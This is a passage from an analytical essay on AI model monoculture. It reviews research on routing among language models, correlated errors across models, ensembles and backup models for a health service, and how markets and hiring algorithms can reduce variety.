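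Wei and colleagues also tried choosing the most informative past prompts to score. This helped a good deal under bandit feedback but made almost no difference when all six models were scored, so a service that runs its models in parallel could just score every sixtieth case. That would give a chatbot with millions of users enough comparisons, but a ward with 200 patients a week would get only three or four a week and, in the example above, would need well over a year to detect the gap.

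This experiment took its models and prompts from a fixed dataset, so it measures how fast a learner finds the best model, not how fast it detects a change. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) did test a change. Its algorithm chooses among three language models whose prices differ by a factor of 530. It receives a score only for the model it uses, because running every model on every prompt would multiply the cost. Results count for less as they age, and one from 1,000 requests ago has about 5 per cent of the weight of a new one. The longer a model goes unused, the more uncertain its score becomes. The algorithm gives uncertain models a bonus, so it eventually tries neglected ones again unless they are too expensive.

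In Taberner-Miller's tests, a simpler bandit method without ParetoBandit's budget control still detected a fall in one model's quality, although its spending overshot the cost target by up to 6.9 times. Bandit feedback can therefore be enough to detect that a model in use has got worse. ParetoBandit also learned about new models fairly quickly. It worked a model with no record into its choices within about 142 requests, including a short initial phase in which it had to try that model.

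Predicting how unused models would have scored would take less compute than running them. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on past performance data and use it to fill in scores for some of the models the learner didn't use. If there are ten models and the predictor covers four unused ones in each round, the part of the regret bound that comes from exploration shrinks to what it would be with two models. Another part of the bound grows with the noise in the predictions. To limit the damage from bad predictions, Sridhar and colleagues run one learner that uses the predictions and one that ignores them, and shift weight to whichever does better.

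Their analysis allows the predictor to be wrong about a model by a fixed amount, which the learner can estimate and subtract. A distribution shift would change that amount. A predictor trained on last year's results will keep predicting last year's scores for a model that nobody runs, so it is least reliable after a shift, which is when a society would need its minority models. Results from actually running models in parallel also go out of date. According to *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), systems trained on several models' answers to the same queries often need new labels and retraining when the queries or the available models change. A service would therefore have to keep running its standbys in parallel, or at least repeat the comparison regularly.

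New models also keep arriving, and an organisation can run only so many at once. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, study a service that may run at most $M$ models and can change the selection only at $K$ fixed dates. If $N$ models arrive over $T$ queries, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{MKT} + \frac{NT}{MK},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term, which they call the model-discovery bottleneck, accounts for good newcomers that wait too long for a trial. Doubling the number of places halves it. In a simulation with 36,497 queries, 11 models and five places, the algorithm tried each newcomer briefly and then settled on nearly the best selection.

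Li and Li conclude that relying on only a few top models is "provably suboptimal", but their theorems don't quite establish this. The guarantee for their own algorithm has a term that shrinks as the service runs more models, while the limit they prove for every algorithm, of order $T^{2/3}$, does not depend on how many models the service runs. The result does support reserving some places for new models, which is different from keeping old models that have fallen behind.

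### Separate groups and shared information

A society might learn about little-used models without any policy, because different groups choose their own models. Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of this exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, and they find the better-known objections less convincing.

One objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that a person it rates badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or each use a different one (a polyculture). In a polyculture, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second may still get no job, because each firm hires someone else. Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives everyone one target to game, but in a polyculture a candidate can pick one firm's algorithm and game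 that.

They also argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, since every outcome follows from one ranking. That is a point in its favour when it comes to noticing failure. But the reply about jobs doesn't apply to the health service. The number of patients an alarm misses isn't fixed, and if every hospital uses the same alarm, it will miss the same kind of patient in all of them.

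Hedden and Raghavan's model of exploration has two options with unknown success rates. Everyone sees a small initial sample of results from both. People then choose in turn, each taking the option with the better average in the results they have seen. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. They then ask whether an observer with all the data would identify the better option. In simulations of 1,000 choices, the observer failed less often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that over a long enough period, several groups always do better than one by this measure.

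The proof uses the fact that a greedy group eventually settles on one option for good. Suppose that, given the initial sample, a group settles on the worse option with probability $p$. With one shared pool, the observer is wrong with probability $p$ in the long run. With $k$ groups, the observer is wrong only if all of them settle on the worse option, which has probability $p^k$. If at least one group settles on each option, results for both keep arriving, and the observer learns which is better. For $p = 0.4$ and three groups, the observer's chance of being wrong falls from 40 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

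The groups themselves gain nothing from choosing separately. Each is as likely as the shared pool to settle on the worse option, so in the long run an average of 40 per cent of people use it either way. Separate choices help only if somebody collects the results from every group and can persuade those that settled on the worse option to switch. Similarly, five hospitals using five different models may each keep their model indefinitely unless someone compares their results on a common score and allows for differences between their patients.

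Assuming that everyone chooses greedily is also pessimistic. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google, Netflix and most other large platforms deliberately show some results that they rate lower, and that a few people with unusual tastes or an appetite for risk can provide enough exploration for everyone. This is less reassuring for hospitals, because a hospital that signs a contract for one model can't vary its choice from patient to patient as a viewer can from film to film.

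In a second simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. No two firms could hire the same person, and all firms saw how every hired candidate performed. For every number of firms tested, polyculture again did better than ordinary monoculture, both in the total performance of the people hired and in how well an observer could identify the best candidates at the end. Competition forced firms in a monoculture to try different candidates, but this exploration was not enough to match the results of polyculture.

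### The ensemble reply

Hedden and Raghavan's main defence of monoculture is that everyone could share an ensemble. They first tested this in a single round of hiring with 1,000 candidates. Each candidate's true value comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each candidate, while in the polyculture each firm has its own. In the ensemble monoculture, all firms share the average of the polyculture's estimates for each candidate.

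Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, followed closely by firms in the polyculture, with those in the ordinary monoculture some way behind. The order was the same whether firms hired one person each in turn or filled ten jobs each at the same time. With ten firms, averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16, which improves every hiring decision. Firms in the polyculture have the same ten estimates between them, but each still decides with an error of 0.5 because it uses only its own.

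The ensemble also did well in the 200-round simulation. It lost much less than either ordinary monoculture or polyculture, and its data were about as good as the polyculture's for identifying the best candidates.

These results considerably weaken the case for polyculture. Ten firms with ten estimates have more information than ten firms that share one, and polyculture's lead over ordinary monoculture in the hiring simulations may come largely from that difference. When both sides have the same information, pooling it works better than dividing it among firms. Only the two-option model, where everyone starts with the same sample, shows a benefit from separate choices alone.

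But someone has to collect the data for each model in the ensemble, build it and maintain it, and Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that this is always feasible. In their example, one hiring algorithm uses a personality test and another uses candidates' social media. Each may add so little to the other that no central designer would pay for both. An ensemble of hiring managers' judgements would need every manager's opinion of every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

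If a health service is about to stop paying for four of its five models, the argument for ensembles is a reason to keep them. It is also a reason not to give some patients a worse model's estimate when a blend of all five would serve everyone better. An ensemble also solves the problem of bandit feedback, because every model produces an estimate for every patient. But the service has to store and score each model's estimates separately. If one of five equally weighted models starts to overestimate risk by 20 percentage points, the average rises by only 4, and staff who see only the average may not notice.

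The simulations leave out some risks. The candidates' true values never change, so equal weights stay right throughout, but a real ensemble would need a rule such as fixed share to move weight away from a component that got worse. A single ensemble also depends on one data feed and one piece of software, and a fault in either would affect every hospital at once. The simulations also assume that the estimates have independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for real algorithms. If the errors of any two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.37, and averaging a hundred only to 0.36.

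## Whether different models fail on different things

Averaging ten estimates helps much less when their errors are correlated, and correlated errors can also make a backup model useless. Whether some minority model will do better when the leading model fails therefore depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Correlated errors and averages

Suppose $N$ estimates have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

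$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one model's variance.

| Correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 44 | 37 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 68 | 64 | 60 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding a second model removes a fifth of the original variance, and adding any number of further models removes at most another fifth.

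The reciprocal of the formula, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, gives the number of independent models that would do as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In simulations where the models kept their error rates but erred independently, the vote was right about 94 per cent of the time.

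### Failing on the same case

A service that switches to a standby isn't averaging anything. It needs to know how often the standby is right where the leader is wrong. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between being wrong on one and being wrong on the other, the chance that both fail on the same case is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

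as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. If both models misjudge 20 per cent of patients, they fail together on 4 per cent when ρ is 0, on 8.8 per cent when it is 0.3 and on 13.6 per cent when it is 0.6. The chance that the standby is right about a patient whom the leader misjudges falls from 80 per cent to 56 and then to 32.

For three or more models, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each misjudge half of all patients, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three models fail on 12.5 per cent of patients. But suppose instead that there are four equally common kinds of patient, and that all three models fail on one kind while a different single model fails on each of the other three. Each model still misjudges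 half of the patients and every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three fail together on 25 per cent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple model of how this happens. With probability $\pi$ a case defeats every model, and otherwise each model errs independently with probability $q$. All $k$ models then fail with probability

$$\pi + (1-\pi)q^k.$$

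If π is 5 per cent and each model's overall error rate is 20 per cent, the correlation between any two models is only 0.21, yet five such models would all fail on just over 5 per cent of cases. Five fully independent models with the same error rate would all fail on 0.03 per cent. Adding a hundred more of the correlated models would not bring the rate of joint failure below 5 per cent.

Chen measured the real rate with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the leading models of mid-2026.

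| Task | Models | Questions | Best model wrong | All models wrong | Best model's failures where another was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 68% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 63 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 55% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 15.4% | 0% | 100% |

In mathematics, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on the same 2.3 per cent of questions, less than half the real figure. The percentages are rough because there were only 17 shared failures in mathematics and five in programming.

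The last column gives only weak support for the premise. Some other model was right on most of the best model's failures, but that is likely with dozens of models, especially on multiple-choice questions, where 51 models guessing at random among four options would almost always include one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that on 98.4 per cent of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent and a majority vote on only 84.3 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them picked the same wrong option.

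It is also hard to tell beforehand which model will be right. Chen tried four ways of choosing a model for each question. The most successful captured 9 per cent of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

The health service doesn't need that skill, because its standby only has to do better than the leader on average over the weeks after a change. But the service will have one or two standbys rather than 66, so the figures in the last column are an upper limit it won't reach.

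### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, averaged across pairs, against 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

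More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On HELM, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were 13.5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer than two average models were. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. Models from different developers can also make nearly the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

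The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. People often misquote it as the chance that two models fail together, and it doesn't measure how often a rival is right when the leader is wrong. It matters more for noticing a failure, because someone can look into a disagreement between two wrong models, but there is no warning if both give the same wrong answer. If the models run a ward alarm that can only answer yes or no, they will always agree when both are wrong.

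Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree, taking into account the probability that each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. It is 0 for independent models and can't exceed 1. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. On both of the test collections they used, similarity rose with accuracy. Their early analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to break the pattern.

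Some of the overlap in models' errors could come from the tests. Where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors. The same problem arises when models are graded against clinical records in which doctors entered the wrong diagnosis.

In another experiment, more relevant to keeping a weaker model, Goel and colleagues trained small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones, with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models were right 86.3 per cent of the time and the small ones 79.2 per cent. At least one model in each small-large pair was right 89.2 per cent of the time on average. These averages imply that the small model was right in only about 21 per cent of the cases where the larger one was wrong. If their errors had been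 independent, it would have been right in about 79 per cent of them.

#### Forecasts of world events

Forecasting is closer to the health service's problem because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its estimate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, but leaving out the most suspicious questions raised the correlation only to 0.78. Spiro compares these correlations with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

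That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one forecaster answered every question with 40 per cent and another with 60, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they never agreed, because all the variation would come from the outcomes. Any set of hard questions raises the correlation in this way, and the human figures come from a different set of questions. The three models are also old now.

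The human crowd on Metaculus forecast much better than any of the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. This isn't a fair test of judgement, because the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, and the models had only the question and some background. Still, the result is a reminder that people can also serve as a backup for a model.

### One vendor and 156 employers

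All of these results come from test questions, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff in a given role from other people by how they play. The same model may screen applicants for several positions. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models rejected 42 per cent of applications on average, and an employer with thousands of applicants seldom looks further at rejected applications.

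Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were turned down for all four. If the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent were turned down every time. pymetrics then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant passed at least 52 models, but people apply only for jobs that suit them. When Bommasani and colleagues limited the simulation to jobs connected with each person's real applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

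They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The experimenters made their fictional applicants about equally appealing, so the firms had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and good judges working separately would often reject the same unsuitable person. The pymetrics records don't show who would have done the job well, so nobody can say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. The study does establish that 156 employers with mostly separate models did not give applicants 156 independent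 chances. The models came from one vendor, pymetrics, and scored applicants on the same games, whose results it reused for up to 330 days.

Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 75 per cent if all the firms had used one model, and 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been purely random. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left far more than independent decisions would. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor candidates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture ultimately leaves more people jobless, but they accept that it reduces the number who have any chance at the start.

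*Monoculture or Multiplicity* used 50 language models and six prediction tasks to test two opposite fears: that all models will reject the same people, and that equally accurate models will treat the same person so differently that the outcome depends on luck. The results fell in between. Few people were rejected by every model, though the models were clearly similar. Rewording the instructions to a single model also produced some variety. This takes little effort, but a service could hardly rely on it if the fault lay in the model itself.

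### How much agreement is too much?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan challenge how most of these studies measure similarity. Kim's and Goel's baselines adjust for how accurate the models are but not for how hard each question is. If every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their errors will overlap even when the models have nothing else in common.

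Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty setting $d_i$ and a sensitivity to ability $a_i$, and puts the chance of a correct answer at

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where Φ turns any number into a probability. (A higher $d_i$ means an easier question.) They then looked for correlation that this didn't explain. With the difficulty settings fixed at zero, the models looked about as similar as in the earlier studies. Once the settings could vary, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs became slightly less alike than independent models would be.

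The result depends as much on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. When they added other developers' models, some of those questions proved easy for the new models, and the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. If the whole industry shared a weakness, the method would treat it as question difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

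This seems to contradict Kohli, who found that difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the nine models' vote and an independent one, or 14 per cent with a finer division of the items. But the two results can both be correct, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' own errors. If every model fails a question that people find easy, Kohli's measure treats it as a shared failing, while Jo and colleagues' measure treats it as a hard question.

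The dispute matters less to the health service when it measures shared failures than when it decides what to do about them. If two models misjudge the same patient, the effect on the patient is the same whether or not the case was hard. The service should therefore measure how often its models fail together, without subtracting the failures that hard cases explain. The cause matters when the service decides what to do next. If the models fail because of a weakness in how developers build them, a different kind of model might help. If the patient's notes lack information that anyone would need, adding a sixth model would waste money, but a new blood test might be worth paying for.

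### Different models from one dataset

Many developers train on much the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study to what extent a learning method can use a single dataset to produce $k$ accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person.

Ideally, each model is trained on its own independent sample. If a training run has probability $q$ of producing a model that misjudges a given patient, then $k$ models trained on separate samples all misjudge that patient with probability $q^k$. For $q = 0.2$ and three models, that is 0.8 per cent. If the models share one sample, the chance that they all misjudge the patient depends on what causes the errors. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and training again with new choices may fix an error caused by an unlucky one. But if the sample was misleading about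 patients like this one, every run will probably make the same mistake.

Their positive result uses replicability, a kind of stability. A replicable method will, with high probability, produce exactly the same model from two different samples if the random choices are the same. The particular sample therefore has little influence on the model, so most of the variation must come from the random choices, which can be redrawn without collecting a new sample. Cohen and colleagues prove that if such a method runs $k$ times on one sample, the chance that all the models misjudge a given person falls exponentially with $k$, at a rate that depends on $q$ and on how replicable the method is.

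They also prove a limit. To bring the chance of joint failure on a particular person down to $\gamma$, a method may need a dataset larger than the usual size by a factor of order $\ln(1/\gamma)$, however cleverly it trains the models. The reason is easiest to see with a rare group of patients who need intensive care but show none of the usual signs. Suppose they make up a fraction $p$ of all patients. A sample of $n$ patients contains none of them with probability

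$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the training sample contains no patients from the group, nothing in the data distinguishes these patients from the many others who don't need intensive care. A model could flag unfamiliar patients at random, but it can't flag many without becoming inaccurate, so a modest number of accurate models will probably all miss the group. If the group makes up 1 per cent of patients ($p$ = 1 per cent), a sample of 100 will leave it out 37 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes a sample of about 460, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 690.

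The proof describes a worst case in which a perfect rule exists and the only difficulty is finding it, so its numbers don't carry over to a hospital, but the mechanism does. Five vendors who train on the same national records will all lack data on the same patients. Cohen and colleagues also assume that future cases come from the same source as the data, which stops being true after a distribution shift. In the middle of 2019, no hospital's records contained a patient with Covid-19, so retraining on them could not have produced a model that could recognize the disease. When the disease arrived, a minority model could have done better only through luck or because it relied on signs that the disease left unchanged.

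### What makes a second model worth keeping

An organisation that wants variety in its models may gain little by buying from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five collections of true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the mixed pairs accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9 per cent of the time against 9.8). With another type of classifier, they did so slightly more often (8.9 per cent against 8.4). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models come from different developers.

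The formula for joint failure shows why the effect is small. For two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both fail from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. But if the less similar model is wrong 25 per cent of the time, that chance rises back to 9.5 per cent.

A less accurate backup model can be the better choice if its errors differ more from those of the leading model. The table compares three hypothetical backups for a leading model that misjudges 20 per cent of patients.

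| Standby | Error rate | Correlation with leader's errors | Right when the leader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the leader | 22% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Model of a different design | 28% | 0.1 | 63% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 50% |

On the Sunday score, the near-copy is clearly the better of the two models, and a service that kept only its runner-up would keep that one. But the near-copy would be much less useful than the other model when the leader fails. The coin also beats the near-copy in those cases, so a model needs to be good at the job as well as have a low correlation with the leader. Chen's results with language models fit this. When three models of unequal quality voted on hard questions, they scored 10 percentage points below their best member on average. When Chen combined three answers from different models of similar quality, the combined answers beat three answers from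 the single best model by 2.7 points.

The service can get these numbers by running the models in parallel and recording the outcomes. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require outcomes, for models that answer questions in words. A tester asks each model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this share an error. The check found between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't find the rest, where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

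All of these studies measured models under fixed conditions. None followed the same models through a large distribution shift, which is the situation the argument for a minority share is about. The closest test is a change of format. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, so that the models had to write their own answers. The best model's accuracy fell from 91 to 77 per cent. The number of questions on which every model failed rose from none to ten, or 12.7 per cent, so no other model was right on more than half of the questions the best model got wrong. Part of this rise comes from the loss of lucky guesses. Still, the result suggests that models which answer correctly where others fail in familiar conditions may stop doing so when the task changes.

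The service can get better evidence by running each candidate on its records from early 2020, on months when laboratory results arrived late, and on patients from a hospital unlike its own, then counting how often the candidate was right where the leader was wrong. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late data were associated with most of the decline, so a model that uses bedside observations may keep working when one that needs laboratory results fails, provided the two don't run on the same cloud service. If the service can afford only one standby, a reasonably accurate model with different inputs and training records is probably a better choice than a runner-up on the Sunday score that learned from the same data as the leader.

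## Whether markets keep enough variety without help

The health service can decide to pay for a standby with different inputs and training records, but nobody can make that decision for a whole society. The case for a deliberate minority share assumes that buyers and suppliers, choosing separately, will leave too little variety. Economic theory offers some support for this assumption, but the recent history of AI models fits it less well.

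### A betting market that works like Hedge

A market can carry out almost the same calculation as Hedge without anyone intending it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who bet repeatedly on whether an event will happen. A contract pays 1 if it does, so its price serves as the market's probability. Every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth. If a trader believes the probability is $p$ and the price $p_m$ is lower, they bet a fraction $(p-p_m)/(1-p_m)$ of their wealth on the event.

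If trader $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of all wealth and believes the probability is $p_i$, the price at which the bets balance is the wealth-weighted average belief,

$$p_m = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

If the event happens, the trader's share becomes $w_i p_i/p_m$. If it doesn't, the share becomes $w_i(1-p_i)/(1-p_m)$. This is Bayes' rule with wealth shares in place of probabilities, so it is also Hedge with log loss and a learning rate of 1. If Trader A gives the event an 80 per cent chance, Trader B gives it a 40 per cent chance and they start with equal wealth, the price is 60 per cent. A then ends the round with two thirds of the money if the event happens.

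Wealth in such a market moves quickly to good forecasters. Whatever the outcomes, the total log loss of the market's prices exceeds trader $i$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the trader's starting share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1 per cent, this limit is about 4.6, however long the market runs.

But the market, like Hedge, also leaves losing forecasters with almost no influence. If the event happens in 80 per cent of rounds, B typically has about $3\times10^{-15}$ of the wealth after 100 rounds. In a market worth a billion dollars, that is less than a thousandth of a cent. If the event then happens in only 40 per cent of rounds, B's forecast needs about 88 more rounds to regain equal influence on the price, and B will probably have stopped trading by then.

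### Sharing as a tax

In this market, the sharing step of the fixed-share algorithm is a wealth tax. After each round, a government takes a fraction $\alpha$ of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally among all $N$ traders. A trader with a share $v$ before the tax pays a net $\alpha(v-1/N)$, so the tax moves wealth from traders with more than the average to those with less. With a tax of 1 per cent, B would typically keep about 2 per cent of the wealth, and its forecast would regain equal influence about ten rounds after the change.

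For AI, the equivalent would be a levy on the revenue of all model suppliers, with the proceeds shared equally among them. This would be easy to abuse, because a supplier could split into two companies and collect twice. The supplier of a near-copy of the leading model would also receive the same payment as the supplier of a model with a different design. These problems don't arise in the mathematics because the list of models is fixed in advance.

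Cautious betting has some of the same effect without a tax. Many real traders bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly stake. If they all use the same λ, each trader's share of the wealth moves only that fraction of the way towards its Bayesian value in each round. This is the slow updating that Bervoets and colleagues recommend when no model is right. With λ = 0.2, B would typically still have around 3 per cent of the wealth after 100 rounds.

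Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders betting on an event with a constant probability of 50 per cent. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than under full Kelly betting, and the price followed recent outcomes. An outcome from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as a new one. This weighting would help if the probability changed, but because it was constant, the weighting only made the price more volatile. Customers who move only part of their business after each comparison of AI models would have a similar effect on suppliers' shares.

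### Which learners survive

Traders can also learn, and a market may favour some ways of learning over others. In *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study investors who learn by different methods while the probabilities of events stay fixed. They prove that the natural logarithm of two investors' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. If one investor's regret grows by 5 more than a rival's, their wealth relative to the rival's therefore falls by a factor of about 148. An investor can keep their share of wealth from shrinking towards zero only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

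Regret that vanishes on average is therefore not enough for a learner to keep its share of the wealth. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth has expected regret that never exceeds a constant. A more flexible learner, which considers every possible probability, has regret that grows like $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, and it eventually loses almost all its wealth to that Bayesian. With two possible outcomes, the flexible learner's share shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, to the order of a thousandth after a million rounds.

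The result reverses if the Bayesian's list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, even if one of them is close. The Bayesian's regret then grows in proportion to time, and any learner whose regret grows more slowly drives it out of the market, though this can take many rounds. In one simulation, the true probability was 70 per cent and the Bayesian's closest hypothesis was 80 per cent. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time, but over a million rounds its rival, which had the true probability on its list, took nearly all of it.

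Markets of this kind favour whoever fits current conditions best. A flexible learner that would cope well with a shift may have little wealth left when the shift comes. Easley and colleagues don't model a shift, but their results suggest that the flexible learner would be better placed than Trader B. At the same rate of growth, recovering from a wealth share of a thousandth takes about a fifth as long as recovering from one of $3\times10^{-15}$.

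AI suppliers differ from Kelly bettors because investors can fund them through years of losses, and customers choose partly by price, habit and what their software supports. The model is more useful as a warning that an efficient market can remove variety than as a forecast of how fast this will happen.

### When both firms adopt the better algorithm

A market can also lose useful variety because each buyer considers only its own results. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms hire in random order, and each picks the highest remaining candidate on the ranking it has chosen.

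A small example shows the conflict. Two firms are hiring from three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the shared algorithm. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

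| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 each if neither had. The total is highest, at 125.3, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its own, slightly worse ranking. Neither firm wants to keep its own ranking, but a payment of 0.4 would persuade one to do so, and the other would gain 2.0. Unlike the wealth tax, this payment goes only to a firm that adds variety.

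Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof relies on two conditions. One is that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with its rival's equally accurate one. The other is that a firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to take the best person.

If the algorithm starts out as accurate as the firms' own rankings and gradually improves, a firm whose rival uses it will at first prefer its own ranking. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that point, the firm would still do better if both firms kept their own rankings, because its rival would be using a less accurate one. A slight further improvement therefore makes adoption the best choice for each firm, yet leaves both worse off than if they had kept their own rankings.

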